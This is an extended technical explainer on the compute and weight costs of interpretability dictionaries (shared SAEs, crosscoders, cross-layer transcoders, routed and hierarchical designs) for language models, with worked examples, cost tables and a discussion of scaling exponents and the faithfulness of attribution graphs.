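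An H-SAE could in principle have more levels, with each active child opening its own dictionary. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) use a similar design in *Digging Deeper* to find concepts in image classifiers. They note that it extends to any depth, but they tested only two discovered levels. On synthetic kitchen scenes, their classifier detected ingredients such as apples with an average score of 0.80 and varieties such as red apples with 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages include only discovered concepts that had already matched a known label with a score above 0.7, so they are little help in estimating how many branches of the tree were meaningless.

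Extra depth would also save little more compute in a dictionary of this size. Moving most of the 16,384 parents down a level would shrink the largest item in the table, but the projections for the 32 active parents would remain. In the 16-million-latent example, harvesting already takes over six times as much compute as scoring the parents, so a third level would be worth adding only if it produced better latents.

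## Is one dictionary across layers cheaper than one per layer?

The designs described so far reduce the compute for a dictionary at one layer, but a large model has dozens of layers. Sharing a dictionary among similar layers has roughly halved the compute needed to cover small models, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Other cross-layer designs usually take more compute than separate dictionaries. A cross-layer transcoder for a 16-layer model has almost five times as many weights as 16 separate transcoders with the same number of latents. Its advantage is that it gives much shorter accounts of how a model reaches an answer, although they can leave out steps the model takes.

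### Why neighbouring layers repeat features

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a feature that one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it, and an SAE at each of those layers needs its own latent for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024), a research note from Anthropic, gives a hypothetical five-layer example. Two features are present at every layer, and the model combines them into a third that is present at the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features.

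Neighbouring layers can also compute a single feature jointly. If two layers each compute part of it from the same inputs, neither depends on the other's output, and together they behave like one wider layer. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.

The repeated features differ somewhat between layers. When the Anthropic team tracked features through an 18-layer model, most were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. A design that shares latents across layers has to either tolerate this drift or store a separate direction for each layer, which takes more weights.

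### Three designs that share latents

One of the designs is based on the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder shows which features are present, but it also approximates how the MLP computes new ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits, the pathways by which features at one layer produce features at later ones.

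A toy example with d = 2 and two layers shows how the designs differ. For one token, the residual stream is (5, 0) before the first MLP, which adds (−1, 3). This makes the stream (4, 3) before the second MLP, which adds (0, 1). Both stream vectors represent the same concept, but its direction has turned by about 37 degrees.

- **A shared SAE** treats the two vectors as separate training examples and has only one direction per latent. The best single direction lies halfway between them and reconstructs both as (4.5, 1.5). The squared error at each layer is 2.5, or 10% of the vector's squared length.
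- **A crosscoder** gives each latent an encoder and a decoder direction for every layer. It adds up the scores from all layers to get one value, here 5. With the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it reconstructs both vectors exactly.
- **A cross-layer transcoder** reads the stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs add at that layer and all later ones. A latent that reads (5, 0) and takes the value 5 can have the decoder directions (−0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0.2), which give (−1, 3) and (0, 1).

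Each direction has d weights, so for a model with 16 layers and d = 2,048, a matrix with one direction for each of 65,536 latents has 134 million weights.

| Design | Total latents | Matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE shared by all layers | 65,536 | 2 | 0.27 billion |
| Six SAEs, each shared by a group of layers | 393,216 | 12 | 1.6 billion |
| A separate SAE or transcoder at each layer | 1,048,576 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
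| Crosscoder | 65,536 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1,048,576 | 152 | 20.4 billion |

In a 16-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder has one encoder matrix per layer, the same as separate transcoders. Its first-layer latents need 16 decoder matrices, its second-layer latents need 15, and so on down to one for the last layer. That makes 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 decoders, or L(L + 1)/2 for L layers. Adding the 16 encoders gives 152 matrices.

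A cross-layer transcoder has (L + 3)/4 times as many weights as separate transcoders, which use 2L matrices for L layers. That is 4.75 times as many for 16 layers, 9.75 for 36 and almost 21 for 80, so its relative size grows with depth even if the number of latents per layer stays the same.

### Group-SAE: one dictionary for similar layers

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, trained one SAE for each group of similar layers. They chose the groups in three steps:

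1. They ran the model on 10 million tokens and measured the average angle between the activation vectors at every pair of layers. The scale runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions.
2. Starting with every layer in its own group, they repeatedly merged the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar layers.
3. For each possible number of groups, they took the largest distance within each group and averaged these. They used the smallest number of groups that kept this average below 0.2, or 36 degrees, because quality fell faster beyond that point.

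The last layer stayed out of the grouping because its errors followed a different pattern, so it needs its own SAE.

Grouping layers reduces the number of SAEs to train but leaves the compute for harvesting activations unchanged. Ghilardi and colleagues tested it on three Pythia models, with 16 latents per dimension and k = 128.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Separate SAEs, FLOPs | Grouped SAEs, FLOPs | Saving |
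|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10^18 | 0.77 × 10^18 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10^18 | 2.21 × 10^18 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10^18 | 5.77 × 10^18 | 53.7% |

Grouping left about 0.015 more of the variance unexplained. In automated tests, the latents were about as interpretable as those of separate SAEs, and there were fewer to explain, which also saves money. As dictionaries get wider, harvesting activations takes up a smaller share of the total compute, so the saving approaches the reduction in the number of SAEs.

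Ghilardi and colleagues also tested smaller SAEs at every layer, which can save the same amount of compute. On Pythia-1B, the grouped SAEs left 0.182 of the variance unexplained and the smaller separate ones left 0.188. Grouping had a clearer advantage in text prediction, where using the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 6.4% with grouped SAEs and 8.1% with smaller ones. Groups of equal size, chosen without measuring similarity, reconstructed no better than the smaller SAEs. Grouping is therefore better than shrinking the dictionaries, but by much less than the 50% saving suggests.

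The widest of these SAEs had only 32,768 latents. Very wide dictionaries are meant to capture rare, specific features, and the experiments don't show whether neighbouring layers share rare features as much as common ones.

### Where the saving comes from

Grouping saves compute because each SAE trains on fewer activations from each layer. Every SAE in the Pythia experiments trained on a billion activation vectors, whether it covered one layer or several. For each token, the program picked one layer of the group at random, so each layer in a group of three supplied about a third of a billion vectors.

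In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained one SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer for every token. This reduces the number of weights and latents, but they report that it takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE at each layer. Most of their runs took 12 to 24 hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and the largest took up to three days on an A100.

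Lawson and colleagues found that latents were often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a latent that became active for a token to stay active at later layers. Over many tokens, the same latents were active at many layers. The layers therefore do share latents, but a shared latent does not usually track one feature from layer to layer.

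Drift could explain this, since a feature whose direction changes between layers might match one latent at an early layer and another at a later one. To test this, the team applied the tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map for each layer to bring that layer's activations closer to those of the last layer. This reduced reconstruction error in most cases but did not clearly make latents active at more layers.

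Sharing a dictionary across layers may become easier in larger models. In larger Pythia models, neighbouring layers had more similar activations, and latents were active at more layers. But the multi-layer SAEs reconstructed newer models less well. With 64 latents per dimension and k = 32, they left about 10% of the variance unexplained on Pythia models, 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, as ordinary SAEs also reconstruct some models better than others.

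### Crosscoders: fewer latents, more compute for each

A crosscoder stores a separate direction for each layer, so it can follow a feature as it drifts. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues tested, the equations are

z = ReLU(W_enc,1 x_1 + … + W_enc,L x_L + b)

x̂_l = W_dec,l z + b_l

where x_l is the activation vector at layer l. The latent values z are the same for all layers. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used the same equations to compare one layer at different points in a model's pretraining, so the name "crosscoder" does not always mean a dictionary that spans layers.

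A crosscoder with F latents trained on L layers takes as much training compute as L separate SAEs with F latents each. Those SAEs have L times as many latents in total, so each crosscoder latent has to contribute much more for the crosscoder to be competitive. On the 18-layer model, the crosscoder did better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which confirms that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as many FLOPs as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

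The loss in that comparison included a sparsity term that penalized a latent separately for each layer it wrote to, so it measured how well a few latents could describe each layer. If the aim is to describe the whole model with few active latents, a feature that persists through ten layers should count only once. With latents counted this way, the crosscoder had a much better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

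Lindsey and colleagues tried to keep this advantage with less compute by letting each latent read and write only a window of neighbouring layers. They varied the window from one layer to all 18 and found no size with an especially good trade-off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. This is consistent with features fading gradually across layers, since any cutoff removes some layers where a feature is still present.

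They also tried a causal version, in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. For the same loss, it took slightly more compute than separate SAEs and slightly less than the full crosscoder, but it needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder. Most of its compute goes to the decoders. The team had not used sparse kernels, but thought these might make the causal version more efficient than separate SAEs. Cross-layer transcoders also spend most of their compute on decoders.

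### What cross-layer transcoders have taken to train

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders and used them to build replacement models, which keep the original model's attention but use the transcoder's predictions instead of the MLPs. Researchers can then trace an answer back through active latents to the words of the prompt, producing an attribution graph.

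The largest transcoders on four models differ widely in size. Draye and colleagues trained the one for Llama-3.2-1B with their CLT-Forge library, and Zhuo and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | Latents across all layers | Training tokens | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | 10 million | 3 billion | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | 21.7% |
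| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 million | 307 million | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | 27.1% |

Even the widest cross-layer transcoder has fewer latents across all layers of Haiku than Anthropic's 2024 SAE had at a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but among openly available models, Qwen3-8B-Base appears to be the largest with a published cross-layer transcoder.

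Ameisen and colleagues also estimated the compute for two open models. A transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 210 H100-hours. One with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 3,844 H100-hours. The weight formula above, at 6 FLOPs per weight per token, gives totals within about 5% of both FLOP estimates. Running Gemma 2 2B to produce the activations would add about 1%.

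The times use Anthropic's assumption that the chips reach half their peak speed, which may be optimistic for most groups. The Llama transcoder has the dimensions of the worked example, with 16 layers and 65,536 latents at each, so it has 20.4 billion weights. (Draye and colleagues' published formula gives a lower count because it leaves out the decoders that write to a latent's own layer.) At 6 FLOPs per weight per token, the training run required 3.8 × 10^19 FLOPs. It took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 chip-hours, about seven times as long as it would have taken at half peak speed. The real gap is larger because the library skipped some of these operations once few enough latents were active.

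Training also needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP, which took about 20 TB of storage for this run. Draye and colleagues reduced that to about 4 TB by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the files. They measured a 12.5% reconstruction error from the rounding. Storing these activations is useful mainly when several runs reuse them, because a single run can compute them as it goes.

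For Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers and d = 4,096, the weight formula gives a cross-layer transcoder 94 billion weights, over eleven times as many as the model itself. Separate transcoders with the same latents would have under 10 billion. At the usual 16 bytes per weight during training, the cross-layer version needs about 1.5 TB of memory. Zhuo and colleagues used 128 GPUs. If each step they timed covers 8,192 tokens, the full run would take about 39 hours with their fastest program and 111 with the baseline. They write that the compute needed for each run kept them from training anything larger.

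### Ways to shrink the decoders

Sparse decoding removes most of the extra arithmetic. If the program skips every zero, almost all the remaining arithmetic is scoring the latents, which takes 2 FLOPs per encoder weight instead of 6 for every encoder and decoder weight. This could reduce compute by a factor of up to 3(L + 3)/2 for L layers, which is 28.5 for 16 layers and 58.5 for 36. The limit for an ordinary SAE is 6. Separate transcoders need the same encoder pass, so in principle the two designs could take nearly equal compute per token.

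In practice, the time saving has been much smaller, at 2.9-fold for Zhuo and colleagues. Communication matters more for cross-layer transcoders than for separate ones, because the chips have to combine predictions for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder needs L times as much network bandwidth per chip for the same arithmetic when latents are divided among chips. Sparse decoding doesn't reduce the number of weights, so all 94 billion still have to fit in memory.

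The activation rule affects how much computation a program can skip, because JumpReLU, which Anthropic used, can send gradients to inactive latents during training, while TopK does not. Zhuo and colleagues used a version of TopK that pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the highest 360 for each token. Fixing the total makes sparse decoding simple, and letting the number per layer vary improves reconstruction in the layers where it is hardest. With 32,768 latents per layer, the pooled version left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% for a fixed ten latents per layer and 32.2% for JumpReLU, even though JumpReLU had 452 active latents. Only 3% of the pooled version's latents were dead, compared with 41% for JumpReLU, which left much of JumpReLU's large decoder unused.

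Two other proposals would also reduce the number of weights. The first would let each latent write to only a few later layers. With a window of five layers, the Qwen transcoder would need 170 decoder matrices instead of 666, and its total number of weights would fall from 94 billion to 28 billion. Experiments with windowed crosscoders suggest that quality would fall too, though those crosscoders read and wrote the residual stream and did not predict MLP outputs.

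The other proposal, from Ameisen and colleagues, is to give each latent one decoder direction and learn one linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all latents. The 16-layer example would need 120 maps of 2,048 × 2,048 weights each, or 0.5 billion weights in total. Adding the ordinary encoders and decoders brings the total to 4.8 billion weights, instead of 20.4 billion.

A linear map shared by all features would work well if their directions all changed in the same way from layer to layer. The crosscoder results suggest otherwise, because some features kept a stable direction while others changed quickly over the same layers. The tuned lens is also a linear map shared by all features at a layer, and it did not clearly make latents active at more layers. A shared map might still capture enough of the drift to be worth using for the compute saved, but no one appears to have published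 a test of it on a cross-layer transcoder.

### What the extra weights buy

The clearest benefit is a shorter attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with separate per-layer transcoders on Anthropic's 18-layer model, using 10 million latents in total for each setup. For one example prompt, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with latents at the first layer.

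Shorter chains also break less often. If a separate transcoder fails to represent a feature at one layer, the researcher cannot trace the path back any further. This probably contributed to the large difference in replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the answer travels from the prompt through latents alone, not reconstruction errors. In another single-prompt example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the separate ones 0.37. On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained paths, they scored 0.80 and 0.78. Across a larger set of prompts, switching from separate to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than any other change of method.

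These comparisons gave both designs the same number of latents, so the cross-layer version had about five times as many weights. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at equal training compute. The cross-layer version was better on some measures and about equal on others, even without sparse kernels, because it needed far fewer latents for the same performance. They conclude that it is at least as compute-efficient for understanding circuits. That conclusion comes from a small model with 17 MLP layers, and the difference in weights per latent is about twice as large for a model with 36 layers.

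The comparison should also include the time people spend reading the graphs. A team trains a transcoder once but may use it to study hundreds of prompts, and people still do much of the interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues note that even graphs pruned to their most important parts often have hundreds of latents and take considerable time to understand. Removing repeated latents could save enough of this work to justify the extra compute, at least for a model that many people study.

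Researchers with less compute often choose a separate transcoder for each layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used this design to study how Gemma 3 4B handles images and text. According to a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, Circuit Tracer, an open library for building attribution graphs, began with per-layer transcoders and added support for cross-layer ones later. Ameisen and colleagues expect that other groups can find interesting results with the simpler per-layer design.

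### When a shorter path is the wrong path

A short path is helpful only if the model computes its answer that way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) describes a misleading short path in a two-layer model built by hand to check whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder predicted both layers' outputs perfectly using only first-layer latents, so its graph showed the answer coming straight from the inputs and left out the intermediate step. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps because each could write only to its own layer.

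The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Anthropic's training method, the penalty on an active latent depends on the combined length of all its decoder directions. A latent that writes equally strongly to nine layers has √9 = 3 times the combined length of a latent that writes to one, while nine separate latents would incur the penalty nine times. TopK encourages the shortcut even more strongly, because a latent takes one of the k places no matter how many layers it writes to.

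It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because no one knows their true circuits. The ICML paper found cases where the two kinds of transcoder gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed a well-known software licence. Separate transcoders showed general latents for lists of verbs contributing to the next word, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had memorised the text. Steering the verb latents changed the output on both this licence and an invented one, which supports the separate transcoders' explanation but doesn't settle which is right.

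The Qwen results also fit this concern. When Zhuo and colleagues let the transcoder distribute its active latents freely across layers, it used 13.8 at layer 3, which is fairly easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 at the last layer. Early latents were evidently supplying part of the reconstruction that later latents would otherwise have supplied. This could be legitimate sharing of persistent features, shortcuts past intermediate steps, or both, and reconstruction error cannot distinguish between them.

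Adding latents may not make a replacement model respond to changes more like the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activity in the original model and in a replacement model for a single prompt. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. A wider dictionary therefore gives better reconstruction and more specific latents, but researchers still have to check important circuits by experimenting on the original model.

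Separate transcoders can be unfaithful as well. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy problem of computing absolute values, where a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs using a different mechanism. But a separate transcoder can't skip an entire layer, so each such error is confined to one layer.

### Could neurons do the same job?

Using the model's own neurons instead takes much less compute, because it requires no dictionary training. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents closely matched a single neuron in both what activated them and what they output. These latents were a minority in most dictionaries, but in late layers they typically accounted for about half of all latent activity.

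They then kept only the most active neurons at each layer and added a small trained correction to the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. At practical levels of sparsity, attribution graphs built from neurons still had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's transcoders.

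In one test, they trained transcoders of different widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that had a close match in a second training run. The narrowest transcoder had about 9,800 matched latents out of 32,000, and the widest had only about 22,000 out of a million. The unmatched latents may still correspond to something real, since two runs can divide the same rare concepts differently, but most of the added width did not produce latents that recurred across runs.

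Transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. The latent responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

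## Do the savings change the slope of the cost curve or only shift it?

The savings mostly shift the cost curve. In theory, sparse kernels and routing together cut the compute for the 16-million-latent example about 46-fold, but no published curve appears to show a design whose advantage keeps growing with width. The savings do flatten the curve over a limited range, because once training the dictionary takes less compute than harvesting the model's activations, extra latents add little to the total. How useful those extra latents are is less certain and may depend on the shape of the activations.

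### Which savings multiply

The table carries the example through two savings. All the figures are operation counts, not timings.

| Design | Dictionary training, FLOPs per token | Total with harvesting | Harvesting's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.2 × 10^11 | 8.4 × 10^11 | 2% |
| Sparse kernels | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 9% |
| Sparse kernels and 32 experts | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^10 | 77% |

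The savings from sparse kernels and routing multiply because the two methods reduce different work. The kernels nearly eliminate five of the six computations in a training step, and routing divides the sixth, the encoder's forward pass, by the number of experts, which is 32. Dictionary training therefore takes 6 × 32 = 192 times less compute. Total compute falls only 46-fold because harvesting still takes 1.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, and it would fall only 60-fold even if dictionary training took no compute. The weights, gradients and optimizer state still fill 2.2 TB.

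The saving from a factored encoder inside each expert would multiply with both savings, but halving the encoder pass at this stage would lower the total by only 12%. The saving from sharing a dictionary among similar layers also multiplies with both, because sharing reduces the number of dictionaries. Routing and hierarchical dictionaries have overlapping savings, because both leave most latents unscored and a hierarchy's parent latents already determine which latents are scored, as a router would. A Matryoshka dictionary saves compute here only if it replaces a sweep over several dictionary sizes.

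The 46-fold figure assumes that a routed dictionary is as good as a dense one of the same width, but the tests contradict this. Mudide and colleagues report a saving of about tenfold at equal error. If that held with 32 experts, matching the dense dictionary would take about 54 million latents. The total saving would then be about 30-fold, and the training state would grow to 7 TB. Running times could improve much less, since the one routed SAE with published timings trained slightly slower than its control.

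### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

Once harvesting activations takes three quarters of the compute, speeding it up matters more than any further change to the dictionary. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire recorded activations at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours.

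By the earlier arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 190 A100-hours for the same number of tokens. Kimi K2 has over 140 times as many parameters but took only 2.5 times as many GPU-hours, partly because Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, so the 2N rule counts only the parameters active for each token. The chips and software may also differ in speed.

Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The team modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models at high speed. The model only read existing text, so it could process many tokens at once. To avoid holding up the model, the program first copied each activation to spare memory on the same GPU. One background thread then moved the activations to the computer's main memory, and another separated the mixed batches by text and wrote them to disk.

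The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. At the same rates, harvesting 40 billion tokens would take ten nodes about 80 hours and fill 440 TB. Goodfire trained an SAE on the stored activations, and the team could then steer the model's reasoning by turning the SAE's latents up or down.

### When several dictionaries share a harvest

Storing activations spreads the compute for harvesting them over every training run that reuses them. If ten routed dictionaries from the example shared one harvest, each would take 5.7 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, less than a third of what a dictionary with its own harvest takes.

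Dictionaries at different layers can also share a harvest, since one forward pass runs through every layer. If the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, routed dictionaries at all of them would take 1.5 × 10^11 FLOPs per token in total, the same as one unrouted dictionary with sparse kernels. Dense dictionaries at every layer would take 2.6 × 10^13, so the combined saving rises from 46-fold to 175-fold.

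Sharing on this scale needs a lot of memory or storage. Training all 32 dictionaries at once would require 70 TB of memory for their training state, which is about 900 chips with 80 GB each. Training them one after another would require storing over 10,000 TB of activations, at 8 KB per vector. Reusing a smaller set of stored activations many times would probably not be enough, because wider dictionaries need more distinct activations, as Koriagin and colleagues found.

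Training the dictionary on a smaller model could reduce both parts of the compute. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAE weights between models of different sizes through an affine map (a matrix plus an offset). They found that small and large models represent features in very similar ways, and they suggest saving compute by training SAEs on the small model and transferring them to the larger one. An SAE would still have to be trained on the larger model to learn concepts that only that model represents.

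### Where the cost curve bends

Total compute grows slowly with width until training the dictionary takes as much compute as harvesting activations. In the example, that happens at about 285,000 latents for a dense dictionary, 1.7 million with sparse kernels, and 55 million with both sparse kernels and 32 experts.

| Latents | Dense, FLOPs per token | Sparse kernels | Sparse kernels and 32 experts |
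|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.6 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 17 million | 8.4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| 268 million | 1.3 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 8.3 × 10^10 |

Each row has 16 times as many latents as the one above. Going from 1 million to 17 million latents multiplies the dense total by 13 but the routed total by only 1.3, so routing does lower the slope over this range. Going from 17 million to 268 million multiplies the routed total by 4.5. Beyond that, the routed total grows almost in proportion to width, as the dense total does.

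If training length follows OpenAI's rule, total compute grows as about M^0.65 well below the bend and M^1.65 well above it. A constant-factor saving in dictionary training therefore moves the bend to a greater width but doesn't change the slope beyond it. Sharing one forward pass across 32 layers makes each dictionary's part of the harvest so small that the bend for the routed design moves back to 1.7 million latents.

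### How much better a dictionary the savings buy

A lab could use the saved compute to train a larger dictionary. The compute law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts how far this would lower reconstruction error. The table starts from a dictionary trained with one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and assumes each saving still holds at the larger size.

| Saving | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
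|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.09 | 0.237 |
| 10-fold | 0.121 | 0.09 | 0.211 |
| 46-fold | 0.107 | 0.09 | 0.197 |
| 175-fold | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.185 |

None of the savings affects the error floor, so even the 175-fold saving removes only 22% of the total error. Much better reconstruction would require a better exponent or a lower floor.

### Does any design have a better exponent?

The Switch SAE is the architecture most likely to change the slope. Mudide and colleagues plotted error against compute on GPT-2 small at k = 32, for dense dictionaries and Switch SAEs with 8 and 64 experts. They describe the scaling as favourable but do not report a fitted exponent. The Switch SAEs had higher error than dense dictionaries of equal width, but the gap shrank as the dictionaries grew, so the Switch SAEs' error must have fallen faster with width.

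That steeper slope probably can't last. With 64 experts, the Switch SAE uses 1/64 of the compute of a dense SAE at every width, so a tenfold saving at equal error means it needs 6.4 times as many latents. If it matched the quality of a dense SAE of the same width, the saving would reach 64-fold, and the two curves would then run in parallel. The saving could grow further only if a routed dictionary did better than a dense one of the same width, which did not happen in any of the team's tests of these designs.

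The exponent improves permanently only if the number of experts grows with the dictionary. The theoretical best case uses about √(2M) experts, but no one appears to have published a scaling curve for dictionaries built this way. The tested dictionaries are also far narrower than those of interest. The widest Switch SAE for which Mudide and colleagues give a size has 196,608 latents, about 1/85 as many as the worked example.

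Exponents are hard to tell apart over a short range of compute. If a design improved the exponent in the GPT-4 law from 0.084 to 0.10, a hundredfold increase in compute would leave reducible error only 7% lower than it would be with the old exponent. A better learning rate could easily have the same effect. Over a millionfold increase, the difference would be 20%.

The other evidence for better exponents is no stronger. The gap between KronSAE and TopK narrows, but this may only be because the TopK dictionaries were undertrained. TopK has a steeper slope than ReLU, but the baseline here already includes that advantage.

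### Could common features use up the new latents?

Even if each latent takes less compute, a wider dictionary may not find many more features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Some features are continuous families of directions, called feature manifolds. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle.

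When the team trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents and levelled off only after dozens. The SAEs used the extra latents to cover the circle more finely, with each latent active on a shorter arc. A wide SAE might therefore gain more from covering common manifolds finely than from learning rare features.

Their model treats training as a way of dividing M latents among features. Feature i, counting from the most common, occurs with a frequency p_i proportional to i^−(1+α). If it receives n_i latents, its loss is n_i^−β. The best division minimises

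p_1 × n_1^−β + p_2 × n_2^−β + …, where n_1 + n_2 + … = M.

At the optimum, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes. This makes n_i proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is larger than α, extra latents on a common feature soon stop helping. The number of features found then grows in proportion to M, and the loss falls as M^−α.
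- If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. The number of features found grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as M^−β.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the number of features found grows as M^0.7. Finding ten times as many features would take 27 times the width. By OpenAI's rule for training length, this would require about 230 times the compute, compared with 45 times if every new latent found a new feature. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

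The team doubts that real SAEs behave this way. The value of 0.05 for β comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, where every point has the same length. Real features also vary in strength. When the synthetic points varied in length as well as direction, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. If real manifolds are like this, each takes only a few latents, and the rest are available for other features.

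The estimate of α is even weaker. In two of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the exponent −(1 + α), which puts α between −0.43 and −0.26. On that reading, α is below any positive β, and the dictionaries are in the harmless regime over the ranks measured. The paper also estimates α from language model scaling laws, with values from 0.07 to 0.34. With β at 0.05, the number of features would then grow as M^0.98 to M^0.78.

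Two other observations are evidence against the problem occurring. If many latents covered one manifold, their decoder directions would be almost identical, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had neighbours that close. The loss should also fall as M^−β in the harmful regime, but the width exponents in OpenAI's fits are 0.16 to 0.26, well above 0.05. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because no one knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds.

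### Extra width helps some layers more than others

The 844 Google dictionaries that Zaher and colleagues compared cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At about 50 active latents, the width exponent started high, fell to a low in the middle layers, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. OpenAI studied a GPT-4 layer at the same relative depth and found an exponent of 0.18, within about 0.03 of the Gemma peak. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, extra width would help less in its middle layers than in the layer OpenAI studied.

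Zaher and colleagues traced much of the variation to two properties of the activations, intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can change within a small neighbourhood. Curvature is how quickly the surface formed by the activations bends away from a plane. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in exponents across the layers of the 9B model. In both models, the two properties together predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than any smooth function of depth did.

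Both properties make reconstruction harder. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes 2^20 (about a million) times as many latents. Curvature matters because any fixed set of k latents can only produce reconstructions in a flat space of at most k dimensions. Following the bend around a point on a surface with intrinsic dimension D takes up to D + D(D + 1)/2 dimensions. For the Gemma layers examined most closely, D ranges from roughly 15 to 26, which gives upper limits of 135 to 377 dimensions, well above k = 50.

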